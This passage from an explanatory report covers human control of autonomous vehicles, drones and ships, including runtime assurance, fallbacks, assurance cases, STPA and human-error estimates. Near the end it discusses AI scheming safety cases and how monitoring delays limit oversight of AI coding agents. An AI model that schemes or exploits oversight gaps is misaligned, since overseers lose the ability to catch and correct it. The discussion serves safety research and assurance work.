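The designers could require three bad readings in a row before triggering a stop, which would add a delay of only 0.2 seconds. This would almost eliminate false alarms only if the errors were independent, and they probably aren't, because a tall building that disturbs one satellite reading will disturb the next few as well. A longer wait would remove more false alarms but also delay genuine stops, just as Uber's system delayed braking by one second in Tempe.

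An automatic stop can also fail to trigger when the system crosses a limit if the stop relies on the component that has failed. A van that calculates its position as 50 metres north of where it really is will drive out of its area, and a stop that uses the same position won't react. An independent source of position would help. McDermid adds that stops become harder to assure when the system uses machine learning and can adapt in operation, since its behaviour may no longer match what the designers tested.

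### Runtime assurance

An automatic stop can also protect against software that is too complex to verify, an approach engineers call runtime assurance. Its best-known form is Simplex, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. NASA researchers Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) describe Simplex as an emerging way to use machine learning and other unverified software in aircraft. The standards body ASTM (2021) follows the same idea in F3269, its practice for uncrewed aircraft.

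Suppose the delivery drone is flying towards closed airspace, and a neural network is controlling it. The system repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The neural network, which is the complex controller, proposes a command to the motors.
2. A simple monitor reads the drone's position and speed and calculates the worst position it could reach before the next check.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still stop the drone outside the closed airspace from there.
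4. If it could, a switch passes the neural network's command to the motors.
5. If it couldn't, the switch disconnects the neural network and connects the backup, which brakes the drone to a hover.

The neural network should regain control only when the drone is well away from the boundary. Otherwise, control might switch back and forth several times a second.

The monitor has to act while the drone is still in permitted airspace. Let S be the set of safe states, here the positions and speeds at which the drone is outside the closed area. Let R be the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the drone in S. A drone flying towards the boundary at full speed from one metre away is in S but not in R, because it cannot stop in time. If the drone starts in R and the switch always acts before the drone can leave R, the drone stays in S whatever the neural network does.

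This argument does not depend on how the neural network works, so designers can show that the drone will stay out of the closed airspace without verifying the network. But they do have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) want a higher level of assurance for the monitor than for the system it monitors, and want designers to assure the action that follows a warning as well. Brat and Pai, who wrote guidance with the US aviation regulator in mind, give separate recommendations for the monitor, the backup and their integration into the aircraft.

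The "complex controller" can also be a person. One of ASTM's worked examples is a ground collision avoidance system. The American F-16 fighter has such a system, which compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has not pulled up by the time it is almost too late, the system rolls the aircraft upright and makes it climb. In 2016 the US Air Force released a video of the system saving a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn.

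Simplex works well for avoiding the ground and staying within airspace boundaries, because a simple program can calculate the distance to them. It works less well for a rule such as "don't hit a child", because a monitor that can recognise children may need software as complex as the software it is checking. Designers can simplify the monitor by using a cruder rule, such as braking for any solid object within stopping distance, but the van will then sometimes brake unnecessarily, for example for a plastic bag.

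### How far from the boundary to switch

The drone has to switch to the backup at a distance D from the boundary:

D = v·t + v²/(2b) + e

Here v is the drone's speed towards the boundary, t the delay before it starts braking, b its braking deceleration and e the possible error in its measured position. Suppose the drone flies straight at the boundary at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². The delay is 0.3 seconds, which covers the position reading, the interval between checks and the motors' response. The measured position may be wrong by up to 3 metres. The drone travels 4.5 metres before it starts braking and 22.5 metres while braking, so D is 4.5 + 22.5 + 3 = 30 metres.

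This assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. But the neural network is still in control then and might be accelerating the drone towards the boundary. If the drone accelerated at 3 m/s², it would reach 15.9 m/s before braking, and D would rise to 33 metres. If a tailwind also reduced its braking to 4 m/s², D would be 39 metres. If the designer had allowed only 30 metres, the drone could stop 9 metres inside the closed airspace.

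A drone that always keeps the worst-case distance of 39 metres from the boundary gives up usable airspace. If it is flying along the boundary and drifting towards it at only 2 metres a second, it can come within about 5 metres before it has to switch. The monitor should therefore recalculate D at every check instead of using one fixed distance. At 30 metres a second straight towards the boundary, D would be about 131 metres, so a lower speed limit would let the drone use much more of the airspace.

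### Reaching a safe place on the road

The drone can hover for a few minutes, but then needs somewhere to land. A van on a motorway also needs somewhere safe to stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) groups the reasons for starting a fallback manoeuvre into faults, reaching the edge of the operating domain, and unexpected events. It considers stopping in a motorway lane usually unsafe, and the hard shoulder usually the least risky place to stop. Stopping in the lane is less dangerous on slower roads, mainly because the difference in speed between the stopped vehicle and other traffic is smaller. A car approaching the stopped van at 110 km/h has about 13 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 30 km/h.

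McDermid estimates that a road vehicle may need to keep operating for only a few tens of seconds to reach the roadside. A van slowing steadily from 90 km/h over 30 seconds still covers 375 metres, perhaps with a lane change. During that time it needs steering, brakes, power and some view of the traffic behind it. *Automated vehicles* warns that a failure could make the vehicle swerve into the left lane and stop in an even riskier position.

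Designers can prepare different fallbacks for different faults. A self-driving van that has lost its rear sensors might slow down in its own lane with its hazard lights on, because changing lanes without those sensors would be more dangerous. If it stops in the lane, it might later move to the shoulder, or rejoin traffic if it is back within its operating domain and the problem is unlikely to recur immediately. To choose the right fallback, the van has to diagnose the fault, possibly with the same software or sensors that have failed.

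### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then moved off again to pull over, with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

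According to Cruise's recall notice, the car's software mistook the impact for a collision from the side and tried to leave the traffic lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and not driven on without checking.

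Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions. San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about driverless cars blocking its crews, so a car that always stopped in place would have caused other problems. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still after a crash like this one.

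The manoeuvre worked much as its designers intended, but the car carried it out when any movement was dangerous. Tests in which a car pulls over after losing a sensor on an empty road would not have revealed this. Designers also have to consider what is happening in and around the car when a fallback starts, because someone may be under the car or a passenger may already have opened a door.

### Fallback at sea

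A ship that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current, and the water may be too deep to anchor. If it drifts at two knots towards rocks 20 nautical miles away, it will reach them in ten hours, before help arrives if the nearest tug is twelve hours away. McDermid points out that a ship may have to continue normal operations for several days to reach port. It could instead stay where it is until a rescue mission brings it in, but holding its position usually requires working engines.

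The IMO code leaves the choice of predefined fallback states to each ship's designers. The ship should enter one of these states when it can't stay within its operational envelope. The designers must define how it enters the state, remains there safely and recovers, and all of this must be testable. Depending on the risks, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state at any time. For example, it might hold its position in a quiet bay but continue slowly along a prepared route in a busy strait.

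The code calls a ship "unsafe" if it is outside its envelope, is not in a fallback state and could have an accident unless someone corrects the problem. Contingency plans apply when the ship goes beyond what a fallback state can handle. *Comments on document MSC 109/5* (2024), a proposal from South Korea and the shipowners' association ICS during the drafting, used colours for a similar distinction. Yellow meant that the ship had left its envelope and should try to return, and red meant that it could not return or that an emergency threatened its seaworthiness.

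A lost radio link is an obvious reason to enter a fallback state. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical crewless cargo ship that someone operates from shore. The ship is on a collision course with a crewed vessel when the link fails, and it switches to autonomous navigation. The other crew expects it to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, but it does not, and people die in the crash. The example also includes rain and the salt that builds up on cameras afterwards, which the designers should have foreseen.

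This fallback is the opposite of Simplex, in which the backup is simpler than the controller it replaces. Here the backup is software that may rarely have controlled the ship, and it has to take over the remote operator's whole job in the middle of an encounter. It needs at least as much supporting evidence as it would if the ship always sailed autonomously.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a less ambitious fallback for the time between an alert and a person's intervention. An AI model that interprets images chooses one short manoeuvre from a list, and the operator can override the choice. Simpler software first limits the list to paths that stay in the water and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The model can therefore make a poor choice without steering the vessel ashore, provided the software has identified the water correctly. But the model and the software use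 the same camera image, so glare could mislead both.

The code also relies heavily on people. Crew and remote operators should always be "able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. A human master remains responsible for the ship and should have the means to intervene. Frizell and Weir, who write mainly about warships, doubt that people can take over at short notice, for much the same reasons as Bainbridge. Nobody can take over a crewless ship while its communications link is broken.

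The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments don't have to apply it. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface*, 2026), and IMO has invited governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*, 2026). Several delegations consider that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*).

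### Is human control always possible?

McDermid's claim that human control is always possible depends on treating decisions made before operation as control. His argument has four steps:

1. People either have the time, knowledge and skill to override a system while it runs, or they don't.
2. If they do, they can control it by intervening.
3. If they don't, they can still decide beforehand whether to let it run.
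4. Deciding whether a system may run is a form of human control.

If all four are true, some form of human control is available for every system. The first two are hard to dispute, at least if the operator's controls work.

The third is true of people in general but not of everyone a system affects. In August 2023, San Francisco officials opposed an expansion of Cruise's paid service, but California's regulators had the power to decide and approved the expansion. A company may also feel unable to refuse a system that its competitors already use, although this pressure makes refusal costly but not impossible.

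The fourth step is the most doubtful, because the decision to deploy may be anyone's last chance to influence the system. In an ordinary control loop, someone observes the result and can respond to it. An approver can do the same, though slowly, if the approval is reversible. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The suspension came too late to help the woman under the car, but it could prevent the fleet from injuring anyone else. Revoking approval would not stop a deployed mine that has no timer, or a program that thousands of strangers have copied.

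A defender of McDermid could reply that an archer controls an arrow without being able to call it back, because the archer can predict its flight and little will change in the second or two before it lands. An autonomous system operating in an open environment for several months is much harder to predict. People may also acquire new reasons to stop it, as when a ceasefire begins while a weapon is still searching for targets. Approval without recall can be control when the system's run is short and predictable, but it becomes less like control as the run gets longer and less predictable. An expiry date helps by limiting how long an earlier decision can have effects.

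Approvers may also lack the knowledge to judge. Even with months to decide, a regulator that gets all its information from the manufacturer is in much the same position as an operator who sees only what the system reports. McDermid recognises this problem and wants to ensure that regulators have the necessary knowledge and skills. At the IMO committee's meeting in May 2026, delegations heard that many developing countries have limited technical expertise and institutions for overseeing autonomous ships. Under the code, a government can have a recognised organisation issue a ship's certificate. This brings in expertise, but the government then relies on that organisation's judgement.

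A regulator who doesn't understand a system can still prevent it from doing harm by refusing it, though this also gives up any benefits. Approving a system without understanding it is a much weaker form of control, because the regulator has the authority to decide but can't tell which decision will prevent harm.

McDermid is right that people can prevent a system from running if they decide before its release and those with the authority are willing to refuse, but this does not mean they can always control it. After approval, their control depends on how well they can predict what the system will do and whether they can still withdraw it. Someone deciding whether to approve the delivery drones could therefore ask the company how long it would take to ground every drone on a busy afternoon, and what would happen to any that had lost their link.

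## Building the argument that control will hold

A company that has estimated how quickly it could ground its drones still has to justify that estimate to a regulator. It can do so with an assurance case, which links a claim to its evidence through an explicit argument.

Suppose a company wants to run fifty driverless electric shuttles between a railway station and a hospital, at up to 25 km/h. A shuttle that meets a situation it can't handle stops and contacts a remote assistant, who can tell it to proceed, suggest a path or hold it where it is. The assistant can also order a moving shuttle to stop. The company wants the regulator to accept that people control these shuttles.

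### One claim at the top

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposes that the regulator of low-speed automated vehicles receive a report describing the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the safety management. The submitted report must also contain an argument for why all this evidence, taken together, is enough. Without that argument, the regulator has to guess what each test result is supposed to prove.

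*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE; Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for such arguments. Its top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The supporting argument has two parts, one covering operation inside the system's defined operating context and the other covering operation outside it. The template takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

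The shuttle company could make a narrower claim about control:

*Whenever a shuttle needs help on its approved route, a remote assistant can prevent it from making a dangerous movement, or the shuttle stops safely by itself.*

No company can promise that its vehicles will never make a dangerous movement, so the claim needs a limit. Suppose the regulator accepts at most five such movements per million vehicle-hours, a figure invented for this example.

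The company also has to show that a shuttle detects when it is leaving its approved route or conditions, sometimes by an indirect measure. In one of SACE's examples, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. It has no instrument to measure that intensity, so it relies on its automatic wipers switching to their fast setting. This is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the limit.

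Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for claims, context and evidence. SACE also marks where a reader should ask for a second argument, about confidence. For example, a list of hazards supports the case only if there is good reason to think it is complete.

### Six supporting claims

The top claim is too broad to test, so the company breaks it into six narrower claims. For each, it names the evidence and a defeater, which is a fact that would make the claim false or the evidence worthless.

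| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: the assistant on duty can stop a shuttle without asking anyone | Rosters, access rights, tests that a stop order overrides other commands | A colleague can release the stop without knowing the reason for it |
| Information: the assistant can tell a safe answer from a dangerous one | Trials using scenes with a known right answer, including rain and darkness | Whatever misled the shuttle also spoils the assistant's picture |
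| Time: the answer comes before it is too late to prevent harm | Response times from trials, waiting times at busy hours | A power cut makes all fifty shuttles ask at once |
| Skill: the assistant can judge the scene and choose the right order | Test results, records of recent practice | The dangerous questions are so rare that nobody has practised them |
| Link: orders arrive within half a second, or the shuttle detects that they haven't | Measurements along the whole route at different times of day | The main and backup networks share a mast |
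| Fallback: the shuttle can stop safely without help anywhere on the route | Tests with disabled sensors and a cut connection on each stretch | The shuttle stops on a level crossing |

Documents often leave authority vague, although it looks like the easiest of the six to prove. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how AI companies describe their control of software agents that work on the companies' own code. They combined published safety frameworks, regulations and other public documents into a description of one generic company. The documents provided for someone to pause or restrict the agents, but did not identify who. They named someone who could expand the agents' deployment, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that such people may exist inside the companies. Even so, an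 outside assessor can't check a claim about authority if the documents don't name who holds it.

The information claim covers the remote assistant's answer as well as the shuttle's question. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), developers must put remote guidance in a form the vehicle can interpret unambiguously. "Go round it" could send the shuttle left or right, so the control system should require the assistant to choose a side.

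Complying with the rules may produce more evidence for some claims than for others. The existing regulations that *Automated vehicles* discusses set some detailed requirements for a remote operator's qualifications and suitability, but describe the workplace and the operator's actions only in general terms. A company could therefore have plenty of evidence about the operator's skill and very little about whether the screen shows what the operator needs.

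To support the time claim, the company has to measure how long the assistant takes to understand the scene as well as to click "proceed". SACE cites a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's sideways position after taking over, far longer than a typical first response.

The skill claim must also cover motivation, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses alongside understanding and control. If the company pays assistants by the number of questions they answer, it creates a defeater for its own claim.

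Development teams often neglect evidence about people's work. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects on autonomous and AI technology and found that only one, about an ambulance service, had used a method for understanding the wider system of people, tasks and organisations.

The claims about the link and the fallback support each other. Shi and colleagues include a comfortable stop after a lost connection among the vehicle's own safety functions, along with a speed limit that depends on how close other objects are. The fallback also has to work before anyone responds, because remote assistance begins only when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, according to the SAE definition quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026).

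The fallback covers only some of the ways the other five claims can fail. It covers a lost link or a slow answer, because the shuttle can detect both and stay where it is. A wrong answer that the shuttle accepts doesn't trigger the fallback, so if the assistant mistakenly says that the road is clear, the shuttle drives on.

### Finding the ways control can fail

The company needs a systematic way to find defeaters, since it has usually already dealt with the ones that come to mind first. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she and John Thomas describe in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA starts with how the system is controlled, whereas many older methods start with a broken part and trace the consequences. It can therefore also reveal accidents in which every part works as designed.

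The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. For the shuttle, an injury is a loss, and one hazard is the shuttle moving while somebody is in its path. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give which orders to whom and what information comes back. The assistant gives orders to the shuttle and receives pictures, speed and position from it. The operations manager gives orders to the assistant.

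Analysts can use this diagram to find problems before anyone has thought about accidents. For each responsibility, they ask what the person or software must know and where that knowledge comes from. For example, the assistant has to hold the shuttle at a stop until passengers are clear of the doors. If the shuttle has cameras at the front and rear but none at the doors, the assistant lacks the information to fulfil this responsibility.

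Next, the analysts check every order for unsafe control actions, which the handbook defines as those that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". The context matters because nobody would design a system with an order that was always dangerous. The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, where the same braking order is necessary after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off.

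There are four ways for a control action to be unsafe:

| How the action is unsafe | Example with the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when needed | The assistant doesn't order a stop when the shuttle moves off with a passenger's coat caught in the door |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The assistant orders "proceed" while a cyclist is hidden behind a parked lorry |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant orders "proceed" before a wheelchair user has left the ramp |
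| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant holds the shuttle for a fire engine, and releases it before the second one has passed |

Only continuous actions, such as holding or braking, can last too long or stop too soon. An order to open the doors can't.

Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could come about. The assistant might order "proceed" because the picture froze two seconds ago, before the cyclist appeared. The company therefore requires the system to show the age of the picture and to reject any order based on an old one. The assistant might also stop a shuttle that was behaving safely, leaving it in the middle of a junction it had been about to clear. SACE warns that an operator who doesn't understand what a system is doing may override it and make matters worse.

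The analysts also have to consider good orders that have no effect. The handbook distinguishes control from obedience. A shuttle that can reject a dangerous order to proceed may also wrongly reject a necessary one. The company might therefore allow the shuttle to refuse an order to move but never an order to stop.

Handing over control creates further opportunities for failure. In a worked example from the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a remote operator requests control of a machine, the fleet's control system approves the request, and the operator later gives control back. The analysts ask what happens if each message is missing. If the message returning control is lost, for example, the operator may believe that the fleet system is in charge while the machine is still waiting for the operator.

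STPA costs least when it starts early, and the handbook recommends beginning before engineers have made the main design decisions. Adding a door camera to a drawing, for example, costs much less than adding one to fifty finished shuttles. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) applies the same idea to the assurance case by building the argument alongside the vehicle.

Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA to software agents and found that delay could make a valid order useless. With a 30-minute monitoring delay, one of the figures in their model, an agent that changed the code every two minutes would make 15 changes before a person learned of the first.

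They acknowledge that another team using the same sources would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are supposed to make judgements open to inspection, not to remove them. A completed STPA table therefore can't prove that the list of hazards is complete. The table also contains no probabilities, so the company needs another method to compare its shuttles with the regulator's limit.

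### When two safeguards share a camera

The assistant can give a wrong answer, but the shuttle checks every answer against its own sensors. To see how much protection this gives, suppose, as an illustration, that a shuttle asks one hazardous question in every 1,000 vehicle-hours, meaning a question to which a wrong answer could cause a dangerous movement. The assistant gets 2 per cent of these questions wrong, and the shuttle fails to reject 10 per cent of wrong answers. The rate of dangerous movements is then:

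0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per hour, or 2 per million hours

This is well below the limit of five. If each of the fifty shuttles runs 4,000 hours a year, the company can expect a dangerous movement about once every two and a half years. Most would presumably hurt nobody, since a person also has to be in the way.

The calculation assumes that the shuttle is as good at catching the assistant's real mistakes as at catching wrong answers in general. But both may depend on the same camera. If the lens is wet and the sun is low, the assistant may miss a cyclist, and the shuttle may miss the same cyclist for the same reason. Suppose that the shuttle fails to reject 80 per cent of the assistant's actual errors:

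0.001 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.000016 per hour, or 16 per million hours

The rate is eight times higher and more than three times the limit, and the fleet makes about three dangerous movements a year. The rate is higher because the assistant and the shuttle fail together, although neither has become worse on average.

Testing each safeguard separately can miss this completely. Suppose one hazardous question in ten comes with a poor view. The assistant errs on 11 per cent of those and on 1 per cent of the rest, an average of 2 per cent. Testers also send the shuttle a wrong answer to every question. It accepts 80 per cent of these answers when the view is poor and about 2.2 per cent otherwise, an average of 10 per cent. Both averages match the figures in the first calculation. But the two safeguards fail together on 0.9 per cent of questions, not the 0.2 per cent found by multiplying the averages,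 and the true rate is 9 per million hours. A company that multiplied the separate test results would report 2 per million hours and believe that it had met the limit.

Under SACE, engineers should therefore look for common causes of failure throughout development. The company could give the assistant a second camera in a different position, or have the shuttle check the answer with radar, which works in low sun. Testers can also give the shuttle real mistakes made by assistants, with the pictures that led to them, instead of inventing wrong answers.

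A second person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2026) describes an analysis of automated trains with an onboard conductor who could intervene in emergencies. The conductor added a safeguard, but also new risks. Responsibility was divided between the conductor and the control room, and the conductor might make wrong assumptions because the two had different information.

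### Where the 2 per cent comes from

These calculations depend on the assistant's error rate. The company can measure it in trials, but hazardous questions are rare, so analysts often estimate such rates with methods from the nuclear industry.

The British engineer Jerry Williams introduced HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in the 1980s. The analyst first assigns the job to one of a few general types, each with a typical error probability. A routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs little skill has a probability of 0.02. The analyst then adjusts this for conditions that make errors more likely:

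error probability = g × [(m₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] …

Here g is the typical probability, m is the most that a condition could multiply it by, and p is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how far the condition applies. A shortage of time has an m of 11, so at a p of 0.2 it multiplies the probability by 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3. Poor feedback from the system has an m of 4, so at a p of 0.5 it multiplies the probability by 2.5. The assistant's error probability becomes 0.02 × 3 × 2.5 = 0.15. Even with an independent check by the shuttle, the rate of dangerous movements would then be 15 per million hours.

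Another analyst could reasonably object that judging a strange traffic scene is a complex task, for which HEART's starting error probability is 0.16, eight times as high. The method provides no way to decide which analyst is right.

SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for working out what is happening and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and equipment design. Barely adequate time multiplies the probability of misjudging the situation by 10, and so does a poorly designed display. Together they raise it to 1, which means the assistant would always be wrong, whereas HEART gave 0.15 for what could be the same workstation.

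SPAR-H also has a rule for dependence between errors. If one error makes a second highly likely, the second's probability rises from P to (1 + P) ÷ 2. Applying this to the shuttle's check would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.55. But the rule was made for successive errors by people, such as two mistakes by the same crew from the same instrument reading, and not for a person and a piece of software.

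In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and others tested HEART and two similar methods. Thirty assessors estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks, mainly from the nuclear industry, for which the researchers knew the actual values. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual value, a respectable result for the field. For the shuttles, however, an error of up to a factor of ten in either direction means that the 2 per cent could really be anything from 0.2 to 20 per cent, and the independent estimate of 2 dangerous movements per million hours could really be anything from 0.2 to 20. The regulator's limit of five lies inside that range, and more than a quarter of the estimates in the study were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

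The methods have even less support when applied to people who supervise AI. The figures come largely from operators who follow written procedures with equipment whose faults engineers understand. There appears to be no comparable test for someone who has watched software succeed for months and must notice the one time it is wrong. HEART has a condition for monotonous work, but it raises the error probability by only 10 per cent in the first half-hour, which seems little given how quickly people's vigilance declines. HEART and SPAR-H are still useful for comparing two designs and for showing which conditions matter most. The company shouldn't use either as its only evidence that the shuttles are below the limit.

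### What laws and standards require

The regulator may have to apply rules written by others, and five documents are especially relevant. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight, and the UN regulation adopted in June 2026 covers driverless vehicles. ISO/IEC TS 8200 is an international technical specification on the controllability of AI systems. UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, and SACE is York's guidance.

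| Document | What developers should show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop a high-risk system, and are aware of automation bias | Law, but its duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | A safety case demonstrates that there is no unreasonable risk | Adopted on 24 June 2026, with a six-month period for objections before it can take effect |
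| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | People can observe the system's state, take control and give it back | Published in 2024, voluntary |
| UL 4600 | A safety case covers a long list of topics and has passed an independent assessment | Third edition published in 2023, voluntary |
| SACE | The system is sufficiently safe inside and outside its operating context | Version 1.1 published in July 2026, guidance only |

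The duties in Article 14 were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply first to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and later to AI in products that already come under European safety law.

Article 14 comes closest to the six claims. It requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it and stop the system in a safe state, which covers much of the content of the claims about authority, information and fallback. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose competent and trained overseers. But Article 14 sets no response time, and a company could install the required stop function without proving, as an assurance case could, that anyone can use it soon enough.

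However, the article would not apply directly to the shuttles, because the Act leaves road vehicles to Europe's separate vehicle rules. It only requires lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they revise those rules. The UN regulation matters more for the shuttles.

An older UN regulation, number 157 on automated lane-keeping, shows what a safety case adds to testing. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that some of the regulation's requirements are specific, such as the distance a car must keep from the one ahead. Testers can check these and record a pass or fail. But no single test can establish that a car meets a general requirement, such as causing no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To show this, the manufacturer needs an argument, supported by quantified evidence, about which collisions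 are foreseeable and why the tests cover them. The shuttle company's top claim is general in the same way.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 is useful for the handover itself because it covers what happens while control passes between the system and a person. SACE is more useful for the operator's role because it lists handover time, monitoring, competency, unsafe override and unclear authority as problems that developers must consider before they rely on an operator. But its guidance ends at deployment, so the company needs other guidance for monitoring the shuttles in service.

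### Cases that look only for good news

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet with the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier.

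Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the deaths. The people who prepared this one had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over thirty years, so their work came to document a conclusion that everyone already held. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

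Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases in general risk confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to anything that doesn't fit. She wanted engineers to focus on trying to show that the system is unsafe, as in hazard analysis. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this bias among the published criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on constructing good arguments and the difficulty of expressing uncertainty.

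The six claims about the shuttle are open to the same objection. An engineer who has to complete the table will find some evidence for every row, and a full table looks convincing. STPA helps by making analysts search for failures, but it doesn't remove the bias. The company's analysts still choose which hazards to examine and may leave out the ones that would delay the launch.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that a good case includes the evidence against it. The British government booklet *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* tells developers to try to make the system misbehave, and adds that if they find no negative evidence, they probably haven't looked hard enough. Developers should also have someone else try, and an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how this can work. The company had argued that certain AI models were unable to scheme,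 which means to pursue hidden goals by deceiving people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original might be wrong.

In one counter-case, reviewers challenged the original case's reliance on human oversight. The original case had compared AI systems with human employees and had not specified what the overseers would do. The reviewers replied that AI systems can work faster than employees, produce more than people can realistically review, and make the same mistake in many places at once. They drew partly on doubts that Google DeepMind had itself written down. Recording doubts, even embarrassing ones, is useful because reviewers can start from them instead of having to discover them.

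Independence alone isn't enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to examine the work properly before supporting it. What the outsiders examine also matters. Waymo (2025) announced that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme by reviewing documents and interviewing staff, and had confirmed that the programme follows the industry's guidance and an international standard on assurance cases. The audit concerned Waymo's processes for creating and managing its claims, but a company can follow a sound process and still reach a wrong conclusion about a particular junction.

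The shuttle's reviewers therefore need access to the raw results, enough time to build a counter-case, and a way to report to the regulator without the company's approval. The company should make someone responsible for each doubt, set a deadline for resolving it, and specify its consequence. For example, it might record that the assistant and the shuttle share a front camera, that both may miss a cyclist when the view is poor, and that the estimated rate is then 9 dangerous movements per million hours, not 2. The head of operations would be responsible for this doubt. Until the shuttles had a radar check that worked in those conditions, they would not be allowed to act on an assistant's "proceed" in low sun or heavy rain, and would have to wait for a member of staff to walk over and look.

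## Testing whether people can exercise the control

The shuttle company's case relies on estimates of how often remote assistants make mistakes. To measure the actual rate, the company has to present assistants with hazards and count their mistakes.

### From a claim to a measurement

"The assistant can stop the shuttle" is too vague to test, because it is true even of someone who succeeds once in ten attempts. A testable claim specifies the situation, the action, the time limit and an acceptable failure rate:

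*If a shuttle sets off towards a person, the assistant helping it orders a stop within three seconds of that person becoming visible on the screen, and fails to do so in less than 1 per cent of cases.*

Both figures are invented. A real company would work out the time limit from the shuttle's acceleration and braking, and the failure rate from the limit its regulator sets.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed procedure for such tests in NUREG-0711, its guide for reviewing human factors in nuclear plant design. Crews work through scenarios in a simulator, and a team that had no part in the design runs the test. The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they perform well. Participants train much as ordinary staff do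 until their performance stops improving, but they don't practise the test scenarios.

That last stage of training can take many hours. Vay's remote drivers needed 400 km to reach a steady pace, which is 16 to 19 hours of driving at the speeds Hans and colleagues report. A test on their first day would therefore have measured how beginners drive.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success, since an assistant can act in time but press the wrong button. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experiment with a simulated tracked robot, separately examines how close to a planned failure people intervene and how well their instructions help the robot recover.

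Tests also need to count needless interventions. Suppose two assistants each watch 1,000 departures, 20 of them dangerous. One stops all 20 dangerous departures and 200 harmless ones, while the other stops 19 dangerous departures and five harmless ones. The first looks better if the testers count only missed dangers, but each sudden stop could throw a standing passenger to the floor. The company therefore needs one limit for missed or late stops and another for needless ones.

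### Why people do better when they expect a failure

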